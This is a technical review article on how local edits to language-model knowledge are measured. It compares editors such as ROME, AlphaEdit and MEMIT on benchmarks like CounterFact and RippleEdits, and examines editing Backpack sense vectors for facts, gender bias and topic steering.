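# Edit locality in language models with explicit memory, sense-vector or codebook components

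## What is a local edit, and how is it measured?

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, typically billions of numbers, until its predictions fit a large body of writing, which lets it reproduce many facts. Given "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", a model trained on enough text about the French film actress continues with "French". Some of these facts go out of date, and some were wrong from the start. Retraining a large model to correct one fact is too expensive, so researchers developed model editing. An edit is a deliberate, lasting change to stored parameters or records, meant to change one behaviour or fact. Edit locality is the degree to which an edit changes that behaviour and leaves all other behaviour as it was. Any unintended change is a side effect.

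Most work on editing concerns the standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A few other designs store part of what the model has learned in separate pieces that a person can inspect and change one at a time. These pieces may be vectors attached to words, slots in a lookup memory, entries in a finite list of codes, or tables indexed by short phrases. This separation makes the designs appealing for editing, but whether the appeal holds up depends on how "local" is defined and measured.

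### From text to next-word scores

A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token it looks up an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for that token. From then on the model keeps one running list of numbers for every position in the text, the hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two contributions to the hidden state. The attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward step computes something new from the state at that position alone. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the state after layer l is

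h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l),

where a(l) comes from attention and m(l) from the feed-forward step. After the last layer the model converts the state at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits. Exponentiating them and dividing by their sum gives the probabilities of the possible next tokens.

Editors usually intervene in the feed-forward step, which uses two matrices of parameters. The first turns the hidden state into a list of activations, k, and the second, W, turns those activations into the contribution m = Wk. A dense transformer applies the same W at every position of every text, so no entry in W is used only for Danielle Darrieux.

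What follows for editing is visible in the algebra of ROME, the editor that Meng and colleagues built. ROME records the activations k\* that occur at the last token of the subject's name and works out the output v\* that would make the model give the new answer. It then replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.

Here C summarises how activations vary together in a sample of Wikipedia text, and Λ is a vector scaled so that Ŵk\* equals v\* exactly. For any other text, with activations k, the edit shifts the output by Λ multiplied by k\*ᵀC⁻¹k, a number that measures how far k overlaps with k\*. A text with half the overlap that k\* has with itself receives half the shift. ROME picks the change that disturbs the other stored associations least, but the edit still shifts the output for every text whose overlap with k\* is not zero.

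AlphaEdit (2025), a later editor, tightens this constraint by restricting the change to directions in which a sample of existing activations has no component, so the matrix gives the same outputs for that sample as before. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, point out that the guarantee covers only the sample and depends on the editor having found the right place to edit.

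### What separate components promise

Suppose instead that part of the model is a table with one row per word, and that the model reads a row only when its word occurs in the text. Each row is a component, a part of the model that one can inspect and edit. The address is the rule that decides which components the model reads for a given input. The backbone is the rest of the network, which all inputs share and which stays fixed during the edit. If a text never causes the model to read the edited row, the edited model performs the same arithmetic on that text as the original and gives exactly the same output. Editing a shared matrix does not guarantee this for arbitrary text.

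The Backpack language model stores several sense vectors for each word and adds them up to score the next word. It has about 800,000 sense vectors, and the editing method in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) changes about ten of them per example. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) edits LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in tables indexed by the last few tokens.

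Figures like "ten out of 800,000" can confuse readers because "local" has three meanings. It can mean a small change, where the edit alters few parameters. It can mean narrow access, where the model reads the altered component on few inputs. Edit locality proper means that few outputs change apart from the ones the editor wanted to change. People who write about these designs readily infer edit locality from a small change, but a small change does not guarantee it.

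Take a table of 50,000 rows with 1,000 numbers in each. Rewriting one row alters 1,000 parameters out of 50 million, or 0.002%. If the row belongs to a rare name that makes up one token in 10,000, about 1% of passages a hundred tokens long will contain it. If it belongs to a word like "the", and that word makes up one token in twenty, more than 99% of such passages will contain it. The two edits change the same number of parameters, yet one can touch a hundredth of all passages and the other nearly all of them. (One occurrence is enough, since attention carries the altered information forward to every later position.)

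The same gap appears in real editing methods. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, with two methods that each change only one layer. Before editing, the model gave the correct answer the higher probability on 83.0% of prompts about neighbouring subjects. This fell to 78.9% after a ROME edit and to 10.3% after ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the new fact).

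Narrow access does not settle the matter either. The model reads the row for "Darrieux" in every text about her, including texts about her birthplace and her films. A rewrite that pushes towards "English" whenever the name appears could change her nationality along with her mother tongue. In the other direction, a component that the model reads constantly can take a small enough change without altering a single answer. Cai and colleagues make part of this precise for tables whose rows add together. On unrelated text, the average squared change in what the lookup delivers is at most

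s · Σ pⱼ‖uⱼ‖²,

where pⱼ is the chance that such a text reads row j, uⱼ is the change to that row, and s is the largest number of edited rows that the model reads at one position. Frequent reading and large changes both raise the ceiling. But the ceiling applies to what enters the backbone. It says nothing definite about the words that come out, because the backbone may damp a disturbance or amplify it, and for that one has to run tests.

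### One edit through the standard tests

CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues released with ROME, is the most common test. It contains 21,919 edit requests. All are deliberately false because an unedited model gives such answers low probability, so a high score cannot come from facts the model already had partly right. One record's edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, and its prompts measure three things.

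Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the new answer on the prompt used for the edit. For "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", CounterFact counts a success if the edited model gives "English" a higher probability than "French". Generalization applies the same test to rewordings that were not used in the edit, such as "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language" preceded by an unrelated sentence. Specificity uses neighbour prompts, which are about other people who share the original answer, and counts a success if that answer is still more probable than the new one. For example, the edited model should still give "French" a higher probability than "English" for "The native language of Montesquieu is". Each record has two rewordings and ten neighbour prompts, and each score is the percentage of successes.

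The scores are coarser than they look because each comparison includes only two candidate answers. For example, the unedited model might give "French" a probability of 0.90 for Montesquieu and "English" 0.01, and the edited model might give them 0.31 and 0.30. The prompt still counts as a success, even though the model now gives the two answers nearly equal probabilities. Meng and colleagues therefore also report the average difference between the two probabilities, but many later papers report only the percentage of successes.

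The overall score also depends on how the three scores are combined. Meng and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which a single bad score drags down. One-layer fine-tuning of GPT-J scores 100.0 for efficacy, 96.6 for generalization and 10.3 for specificity, which gives a harmonic mean of 25.5. Cai and colleagues use the ordinary average, which would be 69.0 for the same three scores.

ZsRE, the other standard test, consists of questions and answers. A typical record has the edit question "What university did Watts Humphrey attend?", with the answer Illinois Institute of Technology, a rewording of that question, and an unrelated question about who played a character's father in the film *Hacksaw Ridge*. In the version that Cai and colleagues use, the score is the share of answer tokens that the model ranks first when given the preceding answer tokens. Efficacy, generalization and specificity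 are this accuracy on the edit question, the rewording and the unrelated question, respectively. Unlike specificity in CounterFact, specificity here is plain accuracy on the unrelated question, so it can rise if the edited model gets right what it used to get wrong.

Meng and colleagues warned in 2022 that this score hardly registers damage, because the unrelated questions come from a huge space of possible facts while spillover mostly affects related subjects. Suresh and Hariharan's results support this. They applied 2,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3 8B on each benchmark, and specificity fell from 89.5 to 69.0 on CounterFact but rose from 31.9 to 32.9 on ZsRE. Someone who saw only the ZsRE scores would conclude that the edits had done no harm. A specificity score also means little without the score before editing, since neither benchmark starts at 100. Reading the 69.0 on CounterFact as a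 31-point loss would overstate the actual loss of 20.5 points by half.

### Texts where the edit should not apply

Montesquieu is an easy case in one respect, because the prompt never mentions Darrieux. A harder test keeps the subject but requires a different fact about it. Hewitt and colleagues wrote sets of hard negatives, which are test texts close to the edited fact in which the edit should not apply, for several kinds of edit. One kind teaches the model a country's capital from a single sentence, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis". Its hard negatives are paragraphs that mention the country and then require the name of another city in it. A model that has only learned to say "Port Louis" after "Mauritius" fails on them. For edits about company bosses, the hard negatives require the name of the chief executive of a company that none of the edits mentioned.

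Hewitt and colleagues score these texts by the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct continuation, so lower is better. They set no pass mark for this score because, they say, nobody knows how much change on such texts is tolerable. For the edits themselves, they require the model to give the right capital a probability of at least 20% in a paragraph far more elaborate than the sentence it learned from. This is stricter than requiring only that the right capital be more probable than one rival answer.

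The measured locality of an edit can depend heavily on the test text. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (October 2026), Ye, Yang and colleagues edited recent models with MEMIT, an extension of ROME that handles many facts at once, and then measured how often the models preferred the new answer on prompts where it was wrong. When the prompt kept the relation and changed the subject, as CounterFact's neighbour prompts do, Llama 3.1 8B preferred the new answer to the correct one in 18% of cases, against 10% before editing. When the prompt kept the subject and changed the relation, the figure was 73%, against 2% before editing. Results for Mistral 7B and Qwen3.5 9B were similar, at 70% and 75%. The effect of the edits was close to making the models give the new answer whenever the subject's name appeared.

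In a model with separate components, an address made of words or phrases will naturally pick out the subject's name, so the model reads the edited component for every question about that subject. Narrow access protects facts about other subjects, such as Montesquieu, but does not by itself protect the other facts about Darrieux, which MEMIT damaged most.

### A budget for average damage

Prompts about particular facts, however well chosen, say little about ordinary text. Hewitt and colleagues add a limit on the model's held-out loss, which is the average of −log p over the tokens of general text that played no part in the edit. The degradation ball of size ε contains every model whose held-out loss is at most 1 + ε times that of the original:

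loss(edited) / loss(original) ≤ 1 + ε.

They compare editing methods only among models inside the ball, meaning those whose loss is at most 1 + ε times the original, and repeat the comparison for ε = 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. If the original loss is 3.0 and ε is 0.0001, an edited model may have a loss of at most 3.0003. A model with a loss of 3.0004 is excluded, even if the edit fixed every fact on the list. The limit is a ratio rather than a fixed amount because an increase of 0.01 matters more for a model with a loss of 2.3 than for one with a loss of 3.4.

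This limit is severe by the standards of the field, and it applies equally to all methods, so none can score better on the edits by doing more general damage than the limit allows. But it only limits the average loss, which can stay low even if a few predictions get much worse. Over a general text of a million tokens, an allowance of 0.0003 per token adds up to 300 units of loss. If an edit ruins a fact by lowering the probability of the correct token from 0.5 to 0.0005, the loss on that token rises by log(1000), or about 6.9. The limit therefore allows 43 ruined facts if nothing else changes, and more if the edit slightly improves other predictions. Ruining a fact that the text never mentions doesn't raise the measured loss. Hard negatives are therefore needed to detect damage close to the edit, while held-out loss detects broad damage.

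### Changes that ought to spread

An edit should also change the facts that follow from the edited one, not only the single answer considered so far. If a model is edited to say that Darrieux's mother tongue is English, it would contradict itself if it still classed that mother tongue as a Romance language instead of a Germanic one. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call the set of facts that must change along with an edit its ripple effect. The size of this set varies widely. Moving Rome from Italy to France would also change the Colosseum's country and the city's language, whereas giving the musician Prince an extra brother would change little else.

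Cohen and colleagues illustrate the six checks in their benchmark, RippleEdits, with an edit that gives Prince an extra brother. Four checks test what should change. The new brother should have Prince as a sibling, and the model should take the brother into account when asked about the professions of Prince's siblings or about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. The edit should also hold under his full name, Prince Roger Nelson. The other two checks test what should stay the same, namely that Tyka Nelson is his sister and who his mother is. Cohen and colleagues kept only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, the editors that change parameters averaged between 38% and 66%. A baseline that put the new fact into the prompt, without changing any parameters, did best. When the edited models failed, they seldom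 kept the old answer. In at least 68% of the failures, they gave a different wrong answer, produced unrelated text or declined to answer.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests the consequences of an edit through chains of facts. For example, a model that learns of a new British Prime Minister should also give a new answer when asked who is married to the Prime Minister. One artificial case makes James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and moves his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The correct answer to "Where is the headquarters of the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator?" then changes from Emeryville to Beijing. Unedited GPT-J answered 40.5% of such multi-hop questions correctly under the original facts. After ROME edits, it recalled 88.3% of the edited facts individually but answered only 7.4% of the multi-hop questions correctly.

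Those results are from 2023, and part of the failure now seems to come from the models and test format of the time. Ye and colleagues put multi-hop questions to edited models in an ordinary chat and had another language model grade the replies for agreement with the edited fact. Qwen3.5 9B scored 65.8 out of 100 after ROME edits, against 6.4 before editing. Of the replies, 57% earned full marks and 24% earned none. Most of the successful replies worked through the chain step by step. Spillover did not improve in the same way. After the same edits, the model wrongly gave the new answer to 67% of the other questions about the edited subject.

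In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editors on GPT-J using RippleEdits. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did change, and 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. AlphaEdit, the editor designed to preserve existing knowledge, had the highest rate of such damage, at 71.2%. They also found that facts whose activations lie close to those of the edited fact suffer more damage, and that moderate closeness is associated with better spread to the facts that should change. They present this as a correlation, since they did not vary the closeness themselves. It is consistent with the ROME formula, in which an edit spreads to other facts through their overlap with the edited one, whether or not they should change.

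Looking up a component by its address limits an edit's side effects, but it also limits the edit's intended consequences. A question about the native language of the star of some film doesn't contain the name Darrieux, so a model that looks her up by name will not read the edited component while it processes the question. The edit can help only if the model writes out her name before it answers. Cai and colleagues give this as the reason their edits work far better when the model reasons step by step.

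### Casting the net wider

All these tests depend on lists of questions that somebody wrote. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark, RippleEdits, covers only facts within two steps of the edit. It does not test, for example, whether editing the capital of France changes the model's answer about the population of Poland, which it should not. Nobody has a good way to list every fact that an edit should leave unchanged.

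Locality can also be measured without writing more questions. *Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to the embeddings of a fact's subject, its relation or the whole prompt, then compares the final hidden states of the original and edited models. Perfect agreement scores 100. On GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit reached 99.6% efficacy on CounterFact but only 67.7 on this measure; on GPT-J it scored 87.1. Ordinary prompts about related topics, with no noise, gave 75.6 on GPT-2 XL and 83.4 on GPT-J. Neighbour prompts therefore clearly miss a good deal of change inside the model. It is less clear how much of that change is harmful, because a noisy embedding corresponds to no actual text, a hidden state can shift without changing the next word, and the new answer may be appropriate for a slightly blurred version of the edited prompt.

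*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns edits that stop a model from reciting memorised text, calls for testing behaviour more directly, with checks at three distances from the edit. The nearest check uses other contexts that need the tokens the edit suppresses. The second uses random contexts and compares the whole next-token distribution before and after the edit using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p before / p after) weighted by the probabilities before. The farthest uses general likelihood and benchmark tasks. The divergence detects changes that CounterFact misses. In the invented Montesquieu example, where "French" fell from 0.90 to 0.31 but stayed ahead of "English", the divergence is at least 0.79, and it would be zero if nothing had changed.

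The number of edits also matters. An editor that passes every test after one edit may fail after thousands, because small disturbances add up. Suresh and Hariharan ran AlphaEdit up to 10,000 edits in steps of 1,000. Its performance held steady to about 3,000 edits, the limit of the original evaluation, and deteriorated after about 5,000. They also tested the edited models on reading comprehension, choosing a sensible ending for a passage, and refusing requests that a model ought to refuse. Large numbers of edits harmed these abilities in models that had them to begin with. Neither efficacy nor specificity measures refusals, so an editor could weaken a model's safety training without lowering its scores on either.

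For designs with separate components, the first step is to establish which texts an edit can affect, which depends on how the edited component is addressed.

| Design | Address | The model reads the component when |
|---|---|---|
| Backpack | Word | the word occurs anywhere in the text so far |
| Product-key memory | Learned key | the slot's key is among the best matches for a query computed from the hidden state |
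| Codebook | Nearest code | the code is among the closest to the layer's current state |
| N-gram table | Recent phrase | the last few tokens form that phrase |
| External database | Database query | the model issues a query that matches the record |

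## Do edits to Backpack sense vectors stay on target?

The Backpack is the easiest of these designs to reason about, because an edited component reaches the output by addition. In *Backpack Language Models*, Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) proposed replacing the transformer with this design so that people could inspect and adjust the model. They trained a version with 170 million parameters on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. Algebra gives the exact effect of an edit to that model on the score of every possible next word, which settles part of the locality question. The rest depends on when the model uses the edited vector, and the evidence on that comes from a handful of experiments from 2023 and 2024, all on small Backpacks.

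### How a Backpack scores the next word

The model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 16 sense vectors for each, about 804,000 in all. A sense vector is a list of 768 numbers that does not depend on the surrounding text, so "nurse" has the same 16 vectors wherever it appears. The vectors divide a word's influence on later words in ways learned in training, which do not line up with dictionary meanings. For example, sense 12 mostly makes related words more likely, and sense 14 of a verb makes its likely objects more likely.

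What does depend on the text is how much each vector counts. A transformer reads the text so far and computes a weight, zero or positive, for every sense of every token in it. The Backpack multiplies each sense vector by its weight and adds up the results:

o = Σⱼ Σₗ αⱼₗ cₗ(xⱼ).

Here xⱼ is the token at position j, cₗ(xⱼ) is its l-th sense vector and αⱼₗ is the weight. The logit of a candidate next word w is the dot product of o with that word's embedding e_w. Since o is a sum, the logit is a sum too:

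logit(w) = Σⱼ Σₗ αⱼₗ (e_w · cₗ(xⱼ)).

Each sense vector gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed score, and the context determines only how strongly those scores count. The weights for each sense number add up to 1 across all positions, so sense 10 of "nurse" shares that total with sense 10 of every other token in the text.

### What the algebra guarantees

Now add a vector d to one sense vector of one token. If the model gives that sense a weight of a at some point in a text, the logit of every word w changes by

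a (e_w · d),

or, for the whole vocabulary at once, by a Eᵀd, where the columns of E are the embeddings. (If the token occurs several times, a is the sum of the weights.)

Suppose an edit to a sense of "Mauritius" raises its score for "Port" by 4, and the context gives that sense a weight of 0.3. The logit of "Port" rises by 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, which multiplies its odds against any word with an unchanged score by e^1.2, or about 3.3. If no other score changes, a probability of 10% becomes 27%. With a weight of only 0.02, the same edit raises the probability from 10% to 10.7%. The edit can't raise the logit by more than 4 in any context, because the weights for one sense number never add up to more than 1.

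Editing a token's sense vectors doesn't change the output for text without that token, because the model doesn't use those vectors there. In text that does contain the token, the edit can only shift the logits in one direction, because the weights on sense vectors are never negative. An edit that raises "Port" relative to "Paris" in one context therefore cannot lower it relative to "Paris" in another. ROME edits don't have this guarantee, because later layers can transform the change differently in each text.

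The weights for a given text also stay the same, but only if the edit leaves the embedding matrix unchanged. A Backpack uses this matrix as input to the transformer that computes the weights, as input to a small network that produces the sense vectors, and to score the candidate next words. Changing the embedding of "nurse" would therefore disturb all three. Changing the small network would alter the senses of every word in the vocabulary. Hewitt and colleagues' 2024 editing method avoids both problems by storing each change d separately and adding it to the chosen sense vector. They use a shared network to produce the sense vectors because storing all 804,000 independently would take about 620 million parameters, compared with 46 million for the network.

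Even then, the guarantee holds only for a fixed text. Once the edited model generates a different word than it would have before the edit, that word becomes part of the text, and all later weights may differ.

The vector d has 768 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so an editor cannot choose each word's score change independently. A change that favours "Port" also favours, to some degree, every word whose embedding points in a similar direction, which can cause side effects.

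The larger risk comes from the weights on the senses, which are set by a transformer that learned when to use each sense from what it contained during training. If the model gives weight to some sense of "Mauritius" both when the next word should be the capital and when it should be a beach resort, writing "Port Louis" into that sense makes the model more likely to predict "Port Louis" in both cases. The vector alone doesn't show this, so detecting it requires checking the weights across many texts or testing the edited model.

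### Turning down a stereotype

The first test of this kind concerned gender. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues noticed that sense 10 of many profession nouns gives higher scores to pronouns that fit the gender stereotype. For "nurse", it gives a high score to "She" and a very low one to "himself". They put each of 40 such nouns into 13 prompts, like "My CEO said that", and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Their bias measure is the average ratio of the larger probability to the smaller, so an unbiased model scores 1.

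The unedited Backpack scored 4.34. Setting sense 10 of the profession noun to zero lowered the score to 2.88, and using five other prompts to choose how much of that sense to remove for each noun lowered it to 2.16. The baseline edit removed the direction that separates "he" from "she" from each noun's embedding in an ordinary transformer. The transformer's score fell only from 7.02 to 6.72, and tuning the amount removed for each noun did not help.

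The paper reports the Backpack's improvements as 44% and 65%, calculated as shares of the ratio's excess over 1. In the first case, the ratio fell by 1.46 out of a possible 3.34. As shares of the whole ratio, the reductions are 34% and 50%. The Backpack was also less biased than the transformer to begin with, and Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues say they have no strong explanation for this.

The result shows that the edit reaches its target. It is less clear whether the edit stays on target, because the test measured only pronouns and sense 10 also affects other words. For "nurse", the sense scores "professional" at 12.21, slightly above "She" at 11.62. In a context that gives the sense a weight of 0.1, deleting it lowers the logit of "She" by 1.16 and the logit of "professional" by 1.22. For "developer", sense 10 lowers the logits of words including "corruption", "HR", "She" and "herself".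 Deleting the sense removes all of these associations.

Sun and Hewitt (2023) repeated the experiment in *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, using a 134-million-parameter Chinese Backpack in which every token is a single character. Most Chinese words for professions have two or more characters, so they edited the senses of one character and measured the effect on the whole word. Removing sense 15 from the character for "arms" lowered the bias ratio of the word for "soldier" from 58.13 to 21.34. Similar edits lowered the ratio for "police" from 23.62 to 9.47 and for "teacher" from 4.69 to 3.65. Projecting the gender direction out of an ordinary transformer lowered the ratio for "soldier" from 70.32 to 55.55 and hardly changed the others.

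Finding the right sense was harder than these figures suggest. When Sun and Hewitt compared how strongly each sense separated "he" from "she", sense 3 stood out, but reducing it lowered the bias for "police" and not for other professions. They were also surprised that removing sense 15 from both characters of a word worked less well than removing it from one. The additive formula allows for this, since the second character's sense may have shifted the output in the opposite direction. Sun and Hewitt suspect that the small, briefly trained model had spread gender information over several senses.

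Editing a character's sense vectors to change one word also affects other words that contain the character. For example, an edit meant for "soldier" that changes the sense vectors of the character for "arms" affects every other word written with that character.

### Steering topics and replacing a company

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues also used the senses to steer whole texts towards a topic. Their method ranks all sense vectors by how strongly they favour the topic's name, multiplies the contributions of the high-ranking ones, and reduces the multiplier towards 1 as the topic appears in the text. This is an intervention, since it leaves the stored vectors unchanged. It is also broad, multiplying the contributions of the top 40% of all sense vectors (about 320,000) by 3 or more at the strongest setting.

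Even so, the Backpack's text still resembled human writing fairly closely. Over 17 topics, the share of texts that a classifier assigned to the intended topic rose from 7.4% to 35.3%, while the score on MAUVE, which measures how closely a body of generated text resembles human writing, fell from 0.92 to 0.83. The comparison method steers an ordinary transformer by adjusting its internal state with gradient steps during generation. When it put a similar share of texts on topic (37.7%), its MAUVE score was only 0.41. The gap was smaller at milder settings, where the Backpack had 24.3% of texts on topic and a MAUVE score of 0.90, and the transformer had 23.9% and 0.81.

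Sun and Hewitt applied the same kind of edit within a single word. The Chinese word for "beach" consists of a character for sand and one for shore. When they multiplied the contribution of the "sand" character by four and kept the word's total contribution constant, the character for "particle" became 1.74 times as likely to follow, and the character for "sea" became 0.62 times as likely. Strengthening the "shore" character instead made "sea" 1.24 times as likely.

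The 2023 experiment closest to fact editing replaced Apple with HP as the company associated with the MacBook. Write r for the embedding of "Apple", h for the embedding of "HP" and c for one sense vector of "MacBook". The method, as Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues describe it, removes from c the part that points along r and adds a matching part along h:

c̃ = c − (c·r / ‖r‖²) r + (c·r / ‖h‖²) h.

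If the two embeddings are at right angles, the score for "Apple" falls to zero and the score for "HP" rises by the amount "Apple" lost. The method is attractive because it leaves some senses of "MacBook" unchanged, namely those that contribute nothing to the score for "Apple" (c·r = 0).

The formula in the paper divides by the squared length of a sense vector of "Apple", but a projection needs the squared length of the embedding r. Hewitt's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design*, repeats this denominator. Taken literally, the formula removes too little if the sense vector is longer than the embedding and too much if it is shorter. If its squared length were half the embedding's, the score for "Apple" would change sign instead of becoming zero. A misprint seems the most likely explanation, because the accompanying text describes the projection.

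The evidence for this edit is a few samples. In two continuations of prompts about the MacBook, the edited model writes about HP and its computing strategy in otherwise ordinary prose. In a third sample, the American football player Tom Brady is with the Colts instead of the Patriots. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues call the experiment qualitative, and they report no success rate and no check on other facts about the MacBook.

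There is reason to expect side effects here. Under the formula above, the score of any other word w changes by

(c·r) [(h·e_w)/‖h‖² − (r·e_w)/‖r‖²],

so words whose embeddings resemble that of "HP" go up, and words whose embeddings resemble that of "Apple" go down. "Dell" would probably gain and "iPhone" would probably lose, although nobody asked for either. Chen and Kim, in *Interpretability and Controllability of Backpack LMs*, a Stanford course project on the same 170-million-parameter model, make a similar prediction. They grouped words by the evidence that the model uses to tell them apart, and they expect an edit to "MacBook" to affect other words in the same groups as "Apple" and "HP".

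Chen and Kim also found a behaviour with no obvious sense to edit. In "the authors laugh and smile", the plural noun requires the plural verb, but the sense vectors of "authors" contribute little to the choice. Most of the difference comes from sense 5 of "the", which favours singular verbs and which the model weights differently after singular and plural nouns. When Chen and Kim used the weights from a plural sentence in the matching singular one, the model switched to the plural verb in all 20 cases of this sentence type. The reverse swap worked in 13 of 20. In simpler sentences with one verb, the swaps worked in 7 of 20 and 1 of 20 cases. Rescaling sense 5 of "the" does change the verbs, but "the" occurs nearly everywhere, so the edit is not confined to sentences containing "authors".

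Hewitt's thesis describes the 2023 evaluations as "proofs of concept" and leaves a stricter measurement of precision to the later editing work.

### Choosing ten senses out of 800,000

In that work, Hewitt and colleagues replaced the hand-picked senses with an automatic procedure called sense finetuning. For each example, such as "The capital of Nauru is Yaren", it scores every sense vector by

weight received while the model predicts the answer − λ × average weight received in general text,

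and selects the highest-scoring ones, between 5 and 12 per example depending on the task. The constant λ is usually 1,000. For a one-token answer, the weight on any one occurrence is at most 1, so a sense of a token that occurs once in the example gets a negative score if it receives more than 0.001 of weight in an average passage of general text. This steers the choice away from words like "the" and towards rare tokens.

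In the Nauru example, the procedure chose senses of "aur", a fragment the tokenizer produces from the country's name. The edit makes those senses give higher scores to "Y" and "aren", the two fragments of "Yaren". Because the edit changes the senses of a fragment, it also affects any other name whose tokenization includes "aur".

Training then adjusts the chosen vectors and nothing else. When the aim is to make an answer y more probable, the gradient of the loss −log p(y) with respect to a chosen sense vector is

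−a (e_y − ē),

where ē is the average of all word embeddings weighted by the model's current predictions. A training step moves in the opposite direction. It pulls the sense towards the answer's embedding and away from whatever the model predicts now, in proportion to the weight a. A further term in the loss penalises divergence from the original model on general text, and training stops at the last pass through the data that keeps the model inside the degradation ball, the limit on held-out loss.

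Each run applies a whole dataset of edits at once. The capitals dataset has 119 countries, so with eight senses each the edit touches at most 952 sense vectors, or 0.12% of the total. There are six datasets, and each has its own pass mark:

- Capitals: the right capital gets a probability of at least 20% in a long paragraph about the country.
- Chief executives (86 companies): the right name gets at least 5%.
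- Stereotypes (1,053 statements, such as one that calls researchers cold-hearted): the stereotyped word gets less than 0.1%.
- Pronouns (20 careers): the probabilities of "he" and "she" are within a factor of 1.5 of each other.
- Verb agreement (240 short sentences with rare verbs): the right verb form is at least 16 times as probable as the wrong one in a more complex sentence.
- New entities (76 paragraphs about people and things that rose to prominence after 2019): names from the opening of the Wikipedia article get at least 5%.

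Hewitt and colleagues compared sense finetuning with two methods that alter shared parameters of the same Backpack. Full finetuning trains all parameters, while LoRA trains small additions to the feed-forward matrices. For each task, they tried 25 random settings of each method on validation data, and they averaged the results over ten runs. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, for sense finetuning, full finetuning and LoRA, in that order.

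| Dataset | Success before editing (%) | Loss may rise by 0.1% | Loss may rise by 0.01% | Loss may rise by 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 9.9 | 8.2 / 4.9 / 3.4 | 4.3 / 2.3 / 1.5 | 2.6 / 2.0 / 1.7 |
| Chief executives | 3.1 | 4.9 / 5.3 / 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.4 / 0.3 | 1.6 / 0.2 / −0.2 |
| Stereotypes | 76.3 | 7.8 / 1.1 / 0.9 | 3.8 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 1.9 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Pronouns | 9.2 | 13.9 / 5.2 / −0.9 | 11.7 / −0.6 / −0.1 | 12.0 / −0.5 / −0.8 |
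| Verb agreement | 56.4 | 16.4 / 16.7 / 15.7 | 15.1 / 2.4 / 1.1 | 10.6 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| New entities | 23.0 | 0.5 / 1.1 / 0.7 | 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.8 | 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.1 |
| Average | 29.6 | 8.6 / 5.7 / 3.4 | 6.0 / 0.8 / 0.6 | 4.8 / 0.3 / 0.1 |

When the limit is made a hundred times tighter, the gain from full finetuning falls from 5.7 points to 0.3, while sense finetuning keeps more than half of its gain. This is the best evidence that editing separate components disturbs general text less than editing shared parameters does, because both methods used the same model, examples and limit.

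The gains are small for facts, however. At the strictest limit, sense finetuning raised the share of paragraphs about capitals that the Backpack passed from 9.9% to 12.5%. Full finetuning gained nearly as much, 2.0 points with a standard error of 0.4. Pronouns and verb agreement account for more than three quarters of the average gain of 4.8 points, and sense finetuning barely helped with new entities at any limit. It seems to work best when the desired change is between a few words that a particular token already influences.

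The comparison also lacks a specialised fact editor, since Hewitt and colleagues report no MEMIT results for the Backpack. They did run MEMIT at the middle limit on Pythia 6.9B, an ordinary transformer about 40 times larger. Given only the example sentences, MEMIT gained 2.7 points on capitals and 1.7 on chief executives. When they also specified which words named the subject, it gained 21.0 and 21.8 points. The models differ too much in size for a direct comparison, but it would be wrong to conclude that sense finetuning beats every editor of shared parameters.

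### Damage close to the edit

Every model in the table has low held-out loss by construction. Hewitt and colleagues also tested the edited models on hard negatives, which are texts that are close to an edit but that the edit should not affect. For stereotypes, these are dictionary definitions of the groups in the examples, and for verb agreement, they are ordinary sentences that use the same nouns and verbs. The next table shows the change in loss on the correct continuation, where a positive number means the edited model did worse.

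| Hard negatives for | Loss before editing | Change at 0.1% limit | Change at 0.01% limit | Change at 0.001% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 10.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chief executives | 18.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Stereotypes | 51.9 | 7.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Verb agreement | 58.1 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Pronouns | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| New entities | 8.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average, sense finetuning | 24.8 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
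| Average, full finetuning | 24.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Average, LoRA | 24.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

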